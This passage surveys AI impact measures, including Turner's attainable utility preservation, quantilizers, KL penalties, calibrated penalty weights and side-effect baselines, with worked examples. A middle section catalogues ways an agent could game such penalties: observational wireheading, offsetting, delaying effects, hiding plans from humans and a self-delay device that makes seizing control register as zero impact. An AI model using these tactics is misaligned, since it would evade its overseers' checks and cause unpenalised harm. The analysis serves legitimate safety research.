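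A large plan can change that ability in two ways. It may use up resources that other goals need. Painting one car pink leaves nearly every option open, but filling the universe with pink cars leaves almost none. Or it may increase the agent's power, by which Turner means a position from which many goals are easier to achieve. Power helps with almost any task, and the previous section gave this instrumental pressure as a reason to expect new loopholes. Turner uses the same fact to defend the penalty, because a gain in power should raise the attainable utility of almost any auxiliary goal, including goals chosen at random.

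That is why he expects a good measure to end the patching. In the flooded field, weakening the dam, persuading the engineer and building the machine all leave the town without water. If AUP assigned each of them the same scaled penalty as the immediate diversion, they would score 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9 at λ = 10, and all would lose to the pump. The designers wouldn't need a separate rule for each, but they would still need to compare attainable utilities at a time when the effects show. A later section discusses that problem.

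Turner defines impact by *our* ability to achieve goals, but AUP measures the agent's ability, which he regards as a workable proxy. The proxy could fail when a plan leaves the agent as capable as before but makes people much worse off, for example by depriving them of something the agent doesn't need for any of its auxiliary goals. Measuring people's ability directly wouldn't easily solve this, because an AI that helps people also changes what they can achieve.

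### What Turner's theorems prove

The 2018 version of AUP is more ambitious than the formula above. Its auxiliary goals are all computable utility functions, meaning every rule a computer program could use to score a history of the agent's actions and observations between 0 and 1. Each goal u has weight 2^−ℓ(u), where ℓ(u) is the length of its program, so simpler goals count more.

To set the scale, the designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The penalty for using it is the impact unit. They allow the agent a budget of N such units, and its score is

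task utility − (sum of the penalties for all its actions) / (N × impact unit)

Task utility also lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has no penalty, so the agent will never choose an action whose scaled penalty is above 1. Turner applies this to an agent that believes there is a 95% chance a person will switch it off. Each of three auxiliary goals is worth 1 if the agent is in a particular square and 0 after shutdown. Disabling the switch raises all three from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, for an average change of 0.95. With N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone even when the agent must stay on to do its task.

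Turner's "no free attainable utility" theorem shows that no useful action has a penalty of exactly zero. If an action changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal in the set. Turner argues that the action must make some favourable observation more or less likely, and that some other goal also assigns a high value to that observation.

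The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. A commenter under *Towards a New Impact Measure* pointed out that the proof is unclear and that a simpler one is available. For any action other than doing nothing, the simpler proof defines a goal that scores 1 for every history in which the agent takes the action and 0 for every history in which it does nothing. The action changes the attainable utility of that goal, whatever else it does. This proof applies equally to picking up a pencil and seizing a government, so it establishes that the penalty is above zero, but not that it is larger for larger impacts. If the only goal affected had a program 1,000 bits long, its weight in the penalty would be 2^−1000.

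Turner also proves that an agent can't reduce its penalty by offsetting after the fact. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent. Under AUP, each action has its own penalty, which can't be negative because it is a sum of absolute values. If rescuing the vase adds 0.2 and returning it adds another 0.2, the total is 0.4. For the same reason, the agent can't get credit for cleaning up its own mess. The proof assumes that the designers compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and that past penalties stay in the total. It doesn't cover offsetting that the agent arranges beforehand.

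### From all goals to a short list

No real agent can calculate its attainable utility for every computable goal. Designers have to use a short list of goals, and the theorem no longer applies because the one goal an action affects may not be on the list. Turner accepts this, but thinks many finite lists will work in practice because power matters for so many goals.

The flooded field gives some idea of how much a poor list of auxiliary goals weakens AUP. With all three goals, the agent picks the pump for any λ between about 5.7 and 40. If the designers forget the town's water supply, the scaled penalties become 0.3 for the pump and 0.8 for the diversion, and the useful range shrinks to between 8 and 20. If they list only the truck, the range is 32 to 48. AUP still works in that case, even though the truck has nothing to do with the river, because diverting a river uses a lot of fuel. But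 the upper limit is only 1.5 times the lower one, compared with seven times when all three goals are listed. If the agent found a way to divert the river that used no more fuel than the pump, no value of λ would make it prefer the pump.

Turner's optimism therefore depends on how far unrelated goals rise and fall together, and there is some evidence that they do. Turner and colleagues expected that designers would otherwise have to generate an enormous number of random goals before one happened to discourage side effects. Five were enough in a small grid world where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner. But that world has few ways to cause harm, so the result doesn't show that five goals, or even five thousand, would cover the plan set of a much more capable agent.

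### How an agent could game AUP

Turner lists several tactics in the 2018 post that would keep an agent's penalty low without keeping its impact low:

- **Observational wireheading.** The agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it suitable observations. AUP's goals score what the agent observes, so the device can hold every auxiliary goal at its old level while the agent pursues its main goal freely.
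- **Earlier offsetting.** The agent starts a chain of events that will reduce a later penalty. For instance, if it expects people to react drastically to its plan, it takes steps in advance to soften the reaction.
- **Impact shunting.** The agent delays an effect until after the period that the penalty covers.
- **Clinginess and concealment.** The agent restrains people, or hides what it is doing from them, so that their reactions don't add to its penalty.

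He adds that there are probably more. A commenter supplied one. Suppose an agent can seize control in 100 steps, and that this is the best opening move for every auxiliary goal. Each step of work normally incurs a penalty, because working now means control at step 100 and idling now means control at step 101. To avoid this, the agent first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it idles at least once in the next 100. It then gains control at step 101 whether it works without a break and is delayed by the device, or idles once and loses that step instead. Working and idling lead to the same attainable utilities at every step, so the measured impact of taking over is zero. Armstrong found another construction, using a subagent, which a later section covers.

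These tactics differ a good deal, but Turner thinks that they share a weakness. An agent that only wanted to complete its task would have no reason to build a device that delays itself. He proposes a test, which he calls intent verification, to catch actions that serve the penalty instead of the task:

1. Before each action, the agent calculates how well it could achieve its main goal by the end of a long period, ignoring the penalty.
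2. It makes the same calculation for doing nothing at that step.
3. If the action doesn't give a strictly higher result, it receives a penalty of 1.01. Since task utility is at most 1, the agent never chooses it.
4. If the action does give a higher result, the usual AUP penalty applies.

Building the delay device and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both fail at the third step, since neither brings the agent closer to its goal. The test requires the designers to divide behaviour into small actions. If "go to the store and buy food" counts as one action, the agent can include some offsetting on the way and still end up closer to its goal. Turner suggests a stricter rule for that case, under which the agent may take only the actions that an agent with no penalty would consider best, or nearly best, and must stop when their impact grows too large.

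### Whether intent verification is another patch

There is a good case for including intent verification in the definition. It follows from a general idea about what it means to pursue a goal and doesn't name any of the tactics. It also appears to exclude the delay device, which isn't among the tactics that Turner lists. A narrow patch against breaking white vases would cover only that case.

However, Turner added the test after people had found ways around the formula. He also added a penalty of 1.01 for any action that the agent expects to increase the impact unit, and for every action if the impact unit falls to zero. Another rule stops the agent from forgetting past penalties. Turner suspected that such extensions correct a finite number of departures from a sound core, which would suggest that the patching ends, but he listed this as an open question.

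The test also seems to have gaps, because an action can serve the task and reduce the penalty at once. The clearest example is an agent that hides its plan from people who would stop it. Hiding the plan makes the goal more attainable, so it passes the test, and the usual penalty has to prevent it. In other cases the test is too strict. An agent that spills oil while fixing a pump isn't allowed to clean it up unless the oil is in its way, because cleaning doesn't help fix the pump. Turner acknowledged that the test might be too strict, but preferred that to its being too lax.

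Intent verification is probably best described as a broad patch. It removes a large class of loopholes at once, which is much better than removing them one at a time, but Turner offers no proof that it removes all of them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated the proposal with Turner in the comments, asked for an argument that covers all possible cases. He said failing to think of a counterexample was unlikely to change his mind, because he had usually already looked for one.

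### The Omni Test and Shah's objection

Arbital's Omni Test is a demanding standard of this kind. In the test, the agent suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. A measure passes if the agent still couldn't exert a large influence without receiving a high impact score. An omnipotent agent can already carry out any plan, so if a measure passed, no increase in capability could produce a new loophole.

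Turner argues that AUP passes. An omnipotent agent can reverse anything, so making a paperclip doesn't change what it can achieve, and the impact unit is zero. Every action then receives the penalty of 1.01, and the agent does nothing. He calls this result trivial and also considers a less extreme case, an agent with a solar system's worth of computing material. He predicts, without proving it, that this agent would keep roughly the same impact budget, because it keeps recalculating the impact unit, and would use the budget more efficiently, perhaps making several times as many paperclips.

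AUP thus passes the Omni Test by making the agent useless, which is close to what Shah was worried about. He argued that a measure can hardly be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophic plan) and useful (able to let the AI do something worthwhile) all at once. To show how easily a measure can fail to be useful, he proposed one that gives every action a penalty of 1.01. By his count, it met all of Turner's published requirements for an impact measure except being a natural concept. AUP might behave similarly. If almost every action makes people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, almost every action changes the agent's attainable utilities, and the agent may be unable to act.

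The objection has some intuitive force. People might welcome one diversion of a river and dread another that changes the agent's abilities just as much. A measure with no information about human values gives both the same penalty, so only the task reward can differ between them. But designers want a penalty because they don't fully trust the task reward.

Turner replied that Shah's claim covers every possible impact measure, and that it is hard to distinguish "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it". He had worked on AUP alone for two months, and it had already overcome several difficulties that had looked insurmountable. One reviewer of the post later wrote that AUP was significantly more progress than they had ever thought possible. Turner also argued that the agent's task would point in roughly the right direction.

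His most interesting reply is that AUP can make an agent care about approval. It gives the agent a strong reason not to change the probability that people will shut it down. If people promise to shut it down only for bad behaviour, it has a reason to avoid whatever they would disapprove of, and so takes some account of their values without the designers having to specify them. Shah liked this idea but thought that it would capture only some of what people want. For example, if an asteroid were about to wipe out humanity, the AI couldn't prevent this, even though it would know that people wanted it to. Turner himself says in his post that the agent would still do small harmful things if it were practically sure of not being found out. Shah also argued that the more AUP relies on approval, the less objective it is.

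Shah said he had not proved his claim, but he wanted anyone proposing an impact measure to explain why the claim didn't apply to it. Krakovna has suggested giving up strict objectivity, arguing that an impact measure only has to be easier to specify than human values as a whole. That seems the more promising answer, but it requires designers to put some information about values into the measure, for instance through their choice of auxiliary goals, and they can get that information wrong.

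### What Turner has said since

Even in 2018, Turner did not claim that AUP was safe for very capable AI. He said that he would be quite surprised if the core idea were wrong, but that the mathematics probably didn't capture it exactly.

In a later review of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he wrote that the post hadn't communicated the key insights well. He now based the argument on power, which he considered the worst part of goal-directed behaviour, and asked what would happen if an agent were penalised for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. In follow-up posts, he distinguished the idea of AUP from any particular formula, and said that a smart enough agent in a rich enough environment could game the formula that uses auxiliary goals. An agent seeks power to achieve its own goal, and it might find a way to gain power that helps only with that goal. He proposed replacing the auxiliary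 goals with the agent's own.

This created a different gap, because an agent can break a vase without affecting its ability to do its own task. Critics objected that the new version therefore no longer prevented ordinary side effects. When Turner and his co-authors tested it in a trained agent, the agent caused about as many side effects as one with no penalty. The revision was much like a patch, except that it changed the definition of impact instead of a list of forbidden plans.

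Turner's doctoral thesis makes more modest claims, mainly that AUP produces cautious behaviour in grid worlds and in more complex simulated environments. He has also added a warning to the 2018 post, which treats a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal. He now considers this a misconception about how AI works, because rewards during training shape the agent's behaviour without necessarily making it aim for more reward. If he is right, designers could find the correct definition of impact, train an AI with it, and still get an agent that aims at something else.

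Other researchers have since adapted AUP to rely less on a correct definition of impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a baseline action but lets designers replace the attainable utilities with any scoring functions. It then adjusts λ while the system is running, using a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit is useful when people can survive and count the mistakes, but it offers much less protection against a single irreversible mistake.

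## The case that the patching need not be completed

A penalty with loopholes can still be worth having if the agent rarely uses them. Without having to find every loophole, designers might have the agent learn which changes people object to, make it search less hard for the top-scoring plan, or adjust the penalty weight while leaving the impact measure unchanged.

### Predicting objections instead of listing exclusions

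Christiano's remark that people are unlikely to build a maximizer with ad hoc penalties was part of a longer disagreement with Yudkowsky on Arbital. He accepts the argument about nearest unblocked strategies, but concludes from it that if people can't write down what they want, they shouldn't build a system that maximizes something they wrote down, with or without exclusions. He therefore doesn't expect the heroin example to apply to what reasonable developers build.

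Christiano sketches an agent that estimates, before it changes something, whether a person would call the change a problem if asked. If the answer is probably yes, it leaves the thing alone. Designers give it information about people's judgments instead of a formula. An agent that predicts badly will be unsure about many changes, but Christiano thinks it could still behave acceptably if it handled that uncertainty well.

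An agent that can't learn which changes are important to people can still use the size of a change as a warning. Suppose it can learn which changes are big, and 1% of big changes are important. A reasonable learner will predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. Whether 1% is enough to make the agent stop and ask depends on the stakes. If an important change does 1,000 units of harm and asking does 1 unit of harm by taking up people's time, each big change has an expected harm of 10 units, so the agent should ask.

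A loophole in the measure of size does less damage here, because size is only one clue to whether people would object. After the first patch in the flooded-field example, the plan to weaken the dam had a measured impact of 0, and nothing else counted against it. A predictor could also use the fact that people object to floods and to tampering with dams. Designers also make corrections differently, by adding another example of an objection, and the agent may generalize from it to plans that nobody has listed.

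Yudkowsky doubts that Christiano's proposal, an agent that chooses actions a person would approve of, gets away from maximization. He bets that once somebody specifies the design in full, the agent will maximize something over a rich set of options. For instance, it might look for the action with the highest predicted approval, and any action whose approval it overestimated would then work like a loophole. Christiano is aware of the danger, and is most concerned about the change from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans may be partly optimized to look low-impact.

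Yudkowsky also objects that people have limited time for checking. He imagines ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day before they get sloppy, for a total of 440. If the AI ranks its proposed changes by how likely each is to be catastrophic, and the catastrophic one comes 1,000th, the checkers stop 560 places short of it.

Twenty-three checkers could get through that list in a day, but a more capable AI might propose 100,000 changes a day, and checking those would take almost 2,300 people. The quality of the ranking also matters. If 1% of 1,000 big changes are important, there are ten to find, and 440 checks in random order would miss five or six of them. With a ranking that put all ten in the top 40, the checkers would find them all. Yudkowsky expects that a limited AI won't have the knowledge to produce such a ranking, and that any procedure strict enough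 to catch the disasters will therefore also flag a huge number of harmless changes. Small AI models can now do quick checks cheaply, which eases the shortage of checkers but doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

He also worries that a learned idea of low impact might fail in some odd case when the AI's options expand, much as the right pattern of static can fool a neural network. Christiano replies that learning has a better track record than working things out by hand, and that low impact seems unlikely to have a clean definition anyway.

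Arbital suggests that even if no formula can separate acceptable large effects from bad ones, an impact measure could sort a plan's effects by size so that people review the largest. The measure would still have to be nearly free of loopholes, because an effect it scores at 0 goes to the bottom of the list. A measure with loopholes is safer as one of several ways to decide what people review than as the only one.

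### Searching less hard

Mild optimization means looking for a plan that is good enough and then stopping. People who ask an AI to paint one car pink want the side effects to be fairly small, but they don't want it to search through weird, extreme plans to reduce its impact at the twentieth decimal place. Loopholes tend to be among those plans, so an agent that searches less hard should find fewer of them.

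The best-known design of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these by expected score and picks at random from the top 10%, or some other share q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this safer than maximizing:

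chance that the quantilizer picks plan a ≤ D(a) / q

where D(a) is the chance of plan a under the base distribution. With q = 0.1, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was.

Suppose engineers asked to dry the flooded field would be equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans. In 999 of them, they run a pump, with rewards spread evenly from 2 to 6. In the last, they weaken the dam, for a reward of 9.8. The first patch is in place, so the penalty does not apply to the dam plan, which ranks first.

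| The agent picks from | Average reward of the pump plans | Chance of weakening the dam | Expected damage from the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 plans | 4.0 | 0.1% | 0.009 |
| the top 10% | 5.8 | 1% | 0.09 |
| the top 1% | 6.0 | 10% | 0.9 |
| the single best plan | none | 100% | 9 |

The top 10% contains 100 plans, and 99 of them are good pumps. The designers didn't need to know that the dam plan existed, only that it was rare among the plans people would ordinarily choose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares choosing a plan at random from this group to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. A maximizer lacks this protection because it may select for a feature that only the rotten apple has.

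The same bound applies to costs. If the score leaves out some cost that is never negative, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under this kind of limit. Carey shows that the guarantee depends on the direction of the error. It holds when the score overvalues plans, provided there is a limit on how much it can undervalue them. A loophole makes the score overvalue a plan, because the penalty understates the harm. If the score can also undervalue plans by any amount, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitating the base distribution is the safest choice.

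Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose scores could mislead an agent. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the scores in all three. A car that earned points for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, a hopping robot that was scored on its forward lean fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers that learned from the best human demonstrations did better than these agents on every task. Compared with agents that copied all the demonstrations, the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

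Choosing q is also risky in practice. In the flooded field, narrowing from the top 10% to the top 1% improves the average pump by only 0.2 but makes the dam ten times as likely. The designers might not notice, because the agent's average reward over all its plans rises from 5.8 to 6.4. *Embedded Agency* warns of this pattern, in which performance seems to improve until a failure that may be sudden.

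Repeated choices weaken the protection further. Suppose a loophole takes three steps and a person has a 1% chance of taking each, so the chance of the whole sequence is one in a million. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can raise the chance of each step to 10%, and so the chance of the sequence to one in a thousand. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

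It isn't clear where a safe base distribution would come from. In *Reframing Impact*, Turner adds that an already powerful agent may have many more catastrophic plans among its ordinary ones. If 100 of the 1,000 plans for the field flooded the town and outscored every plan that used a pump, all the plans in the top 10% would flood the town.

### Whether some part of the system still maximizes

An agent that aims only for a good enough result might get it by building a maximizer. Taylor's answer, as MIRI reports it, is that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That answer is probably weaker now than it was in 2015, because people routinely hand tasks to AI agents, and a distribution learned from ordinary behaviour may include "give the job to a powerful optimizer" among its common plans. *Embedded Agency* similarly argues that a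 quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds another agent.

Language-model developers use a looser restraint that leaves the maximizer in place. They commonly train a model to maximize

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

where KL divergence measures how far the model's choices have moved from those of the base model, and β plays the same part as λ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that this doesn't solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare outputs have enormously overestimated rewards.

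Suppose the base model produces some output one time in a million, and training raises this to one in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, because it depends on the logarithm of the change. If the output is mistakenly given a reward of 1,000, the expected reward rises by about 10, so at β = 1 the gain far exceeds the penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could produce the same output at most one time in 100,000.

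*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different weakness. Designers rarely have the trusted behaviour itself, so they use a model that predicts it. An uncertain predictor has to give some probability to things the trusted person would never do, and an advanced agent may be able to exploit this. The paper proves that the KL limit becomes unreliable under these conditions. Language models in 2024 were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but an experiment with one gave evidence that the result could matter in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do."

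Despite these problems, the alignment researcher Abram Demski prefers mild optimization to impact measures as a backup plan. An impact penalty still allows a lot of optimization pressure on a formula that isn't quite right, which can lead to the next loophole. A mild optimizer might cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact agent would at least try to avoid one, but Demski thinks negligence is the easier problem to work on. Designers can also use both, as in the table above, where the quantilizer ranks plans by a score that includes a penalty.

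### Starting with a tiny impact budget

Turner's 2018 version of AUP gives the agent a budget of N impact units, so a larger N means a lighter penalty. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he proposes starting with a very small N and raising it slowly. The designers would stop as soon as the system is intelligent enough to be useful, because they can't know beforehand which plans the next increase will allow.

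The flooded field example shows how much inaccuracy this method tolerates. Raising the budget is equivalent to lowering λ, so suppose the designers start with a high λ and bring it down. If the formula counts all the damage, the agent runs the pump for any λ between 0.5 and 6. The designers would therefore have to overshoot by a factor of 12 to cause a disaster.

Now suppose a leak makes the formula register only 5 of the dam plan's 9 units. The agent runs the pump for any λ between 0.95 and 6, so the designers can still overshoot by a factor of six. If the formula registers 2 units, the range shrinks to between 3.8 and 6. At about 1.6 units or fewer, the range disappears, and the agent goes straight from doing nothing to weakening the dam as λ falls. So in this example, the method still works if the formula misses about four-fifths of the damage, provided the designers lower λ in small enough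 steps.

Turner later looked for conditions that would give designers such a margin without a list of every plan. If all task scores lie between 0 and 1, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the measured impact of any reasonable one, and the reasonable plans' scores differ by at least 0.3, then the budget at which a catastrophe first becomes attractive is at least three times the budget at which a reasonable plan does. This margin is relative, so the designers also need a safe starting budget, for which Turner suggests the measured impact of making one paperclip.

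The condition refers to measured impact, so the margin can fail if the formula entirely misses a catastrophic plan. People also have to stop raising the budget in time. Demski warned Turner that greedy human reasoning would likely lead people to abuse the scheme. Turner agreed, but could see no way to find the lowest useful budget automatically without bringing in human values.

### Adjusting the weight after observed losses

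The version of AUP in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, replaces attainable utilities with scores from several overseers. An overseer might be a small language model asked to look for dishonesty, for example. The baseline is a cautious action, and after each step a simple rule changes λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the result was, α is the average loss the designers are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment to λ. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.09 and a step without any loss lowers it by 0.01. Nine steps without loss therefore cancel one full loss, so λ holds steady when the agent causes a full loss in one step out of ten.

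The guarantee requires the method to be "eventually safe". This means that there is some level of λ such that, whenever λ stays at or above it for a fixed number of steps, the average loss over those steps is acceptably low in any situation. Overman and Bayati meet this condition by assuming that the baseline action never causes a loss and that every other action has a penalty above zero. At some finite weight, which they call λ̄, the agent then always takes the baseline action. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss over the first T steps satisfies

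average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

If λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the extra term is 11/T, which is 11 percentage points after 100 steps and about 0.1 percentage points after 10,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

They tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels ethical violations such as deception, theft and physical harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, respect for others' autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline action was the option with the fewest violations, and only avoidable violations counted as losses. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

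| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to the targets or below. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target cut violations by about two-fifths without reducing reward, probably because the ethical options there often lead to high scores. The trade-off is sharper in *Pendragon Rising*, where a 10% target reduced reward to 76% of its unrestricted level. Sonnet also detected the violations, so these results are evidence only about violations that an AI judge can detect.

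A separate experiment compared the method with AUP at a fixed weight. An agent had to cross a grid without harming animals, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. Both versions caused harm on 22% to 23% of steps, but the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with the fixed weight. The adjustable weight let the agent move more freely when the risk was low, while the fixed weight made it wait for up to 33 steps in a row even in winter.

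### What the calibrated weight leaves out

A bound on the rate of losses doesn't ensure that the agent does anything useful. Suppose the agent faces the flooded field repeatedly, and the penalty registers only 0.1 of the dam plan's 9 units of damage. The dam then scores higher than the pump at every λ, and the agent stops choosing it only when λ reaches 98. At that weight the pump scores 6 − 98 = −92, so the agent does nothing. With a loss target of 10%, the agent would settle into weakening the dam in about one round in ten and doing nothing in the rest, meeting the target without ever running the pump.

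Overman and Bayati assume that every action except the baseline has a penalty above zero. This assumption excludes plans that the penalty misses completely, so designers still have to patch the penalty to cover those plans.

The rule also responds only to losses that people observe. If the agent causes harm and nobody notices, the step counts as clean and λ goes down. With the numbers above, 100 steps of unnoticed harm would reduce λ by 1, which is more than the highest average value it reached in either game. If people notice half of the losses, the method keeps the observed rate at the target while the true rate can be twice the target. Random errors in the observations mostly cancel out over time, but errors that all go in one direction do not.

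Delay is less of a problem if it has a known limit. If every loss is discovered within D steps, the bound grows by D/T, which is negligible when the run length T is large. But someone still has to notice the damage and trace it to the action that caused it. For extremely rare catastrophes, Overman and Bayati describe the method as a complement to monitoring individual actions.

### Competition over the budget

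All these methods slow an agent down or restrict what it can do, and developers compete with one another. Turner's reasons for pessimism about impact measures included the pressure to cut corners and the extra training time needed if everyone starts with a small budget and raises it slowly. He also pointed out that if several developers have dangerous AI, the first to set the budget too high or drop the penalty "ends the game." Demski thinks it is bad to give people a slider from safety to capability and hope they leave it near safety.

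Christiano doubts that a budget would help much even if everyone respected it. He expects AI to make the world change faster and faster, until people rely on AI to cope and don't feel they have time to step back. They will want AI to help them negotiate agreements and improve institutions, which are large effects by any measure. He isn't convinced that the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the good ones.

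How tempting it is for a developer to drop the penalty will depend on the task. In *Pendragon Rising*, a developer with a 10% target could earn 31% more reward by dropping it, while in *Hero of Kendrickstone* a developer with a 15% target would gain nothing. Competition should therefore put the most pressure on the budget in tasks where harm and reward have the same cause, which are also the tasks where patching takes longest to finish.

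## Whether a penalty can count delayed effects

In the flooded-field example, the first patch counted only the changes the agent made by day 1, so the agent weakened a dam that gave way later. Real side-effect penalties have had similar trouble with timing. Researchers have changed the baseline several times, each time fixing one bad incentive and exposing another.

### Holding the world still

The starting-state baseline works well when the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Otherwise, it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway.

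Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world called Sushi to test for this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt on the way doesn't slow it down. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state scores higher if it takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. It is most worrying when an agent stops people from doing more important things, which the next section covers.

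The inaction baseline removes the incentive. The person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the meal appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

### Undoing the task

The inaction baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. A second grid world, Vase, has the earlier example, in which an agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. The agent earns 50 points for the rescue, and each run lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty counts the intact vase as a deviation at every step until the agent puts it back.

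The stepwise inaction baseline prevents this offsetting. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so a safe vase is the new default. The agent is penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by reversing it.

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents with each baseline and several ways of measuring change. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 20 times. They also used a third grid world, Box, in which the quickest route to the goal requires pushing a box into a corner where it gets permanently stuck. The table gives the results for relative reachability and for their version of AUP.

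| Does the agent behave well? | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: leaves the dish alone | no | yes | yes |
| Vase: keeps the rescued vase off the belt | yes | only in some versions | yes |
| Box: keeps the box out of the corner | yes | yes | yes |

The relative reachability exceptions in the middle of the table occur because one version of that penalty counts only permanent losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so that version doesn't penalize the rescue, and the agent has nothing to offset.

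Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, so the failures in those two tests came mostly from the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues chose each penalty weight by checking a measure of true performance that the agent couldn't see. Designers outside a simulation have no such measure, so the results show how well each baseline can do at its best weight, but not how easily designers would find that weight.

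### Effects that arrive later

The simplest stepwise baseline compares the world just after an action with the world just after one step of doing nothing. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the moving belt. The vase is still intact at the moment of comparison. By the time it breaks, the agent is doing nothing, as in the baseline, so the breakage incurs no penalty.

Measures of ability can catch some delayed effects unaided. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building and can't catch it, the agent immediately loses the ability to put the vase back on its shelf, and relative reachability penalizes that loss. These measures work least well when the agent could still reverse the effect but doesn't. While the vase is on the belt, the agent can pick it up again, so its options have hardly changed. The same is true of a weakened dam that the agent could repair at any time before it collapses.

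Inaction rollouts are the patch for this. The agent forecasts what would follow if it took the action and then did nothing, and compares this with what would follow if it did nothing from the start of that step. In the first forecast the vase breaks, and in the second it doesn't. Turner and colleagues compared the two forecasts at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, using a rollout value for each state:

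rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Vₖ is how well the agent could achieve some goal after k more steps of doing nothing, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The weights add up to 1. If γ is 0.99 and the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the permanent loss counts for 0.99², or 98%, of its full size.

When the forecast assumes inaction, the penalty can also count harm that the agent will never cause. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may jump but can't plan its landing in the rollout, because the rollout assumes that it does nothing more. In a similar case from Turner's 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an agent had to cross the path of a moving dog without running it over. The agent waited until near the end of its plan, because stopping halfway across would have been harmful. Turner regards this caution as an advantage, since people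 might switch the agent off halfway through a plan.

In other situations, the penalty misses harm because it compares outcomes with inaction, and inaction is itself dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill the coffee inside, so the penalty doesn't count coffee the agent spills while driving. They suggest "keep following the road" as a better default, but designers would need a different default for each kind of task.

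### When the agent should undo something

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a delayed effect that rollouts don't handle properly. An agent has to go to a shop, so it opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. The rollout correctly predicts this when the agent opens the door, and the agent is penalized for the broken vase. Once the agent is outside, though, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does nothing to offset the penalty it has already received.

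The following penalties illustrate the problem, if a broken vase counts as 4 units and the door itself as nothing.

| Penalty | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting all changes | 4 | 8 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting only losses | 4 | 4 |
| Inaction from the start, judged at the end | 4 | 0 |

A penalty that counts all changes, as AUP does, is higher for closing the door than for leaving it open, because saving the vase is a change from the new default, in which the vase breaks. Only the older inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door.

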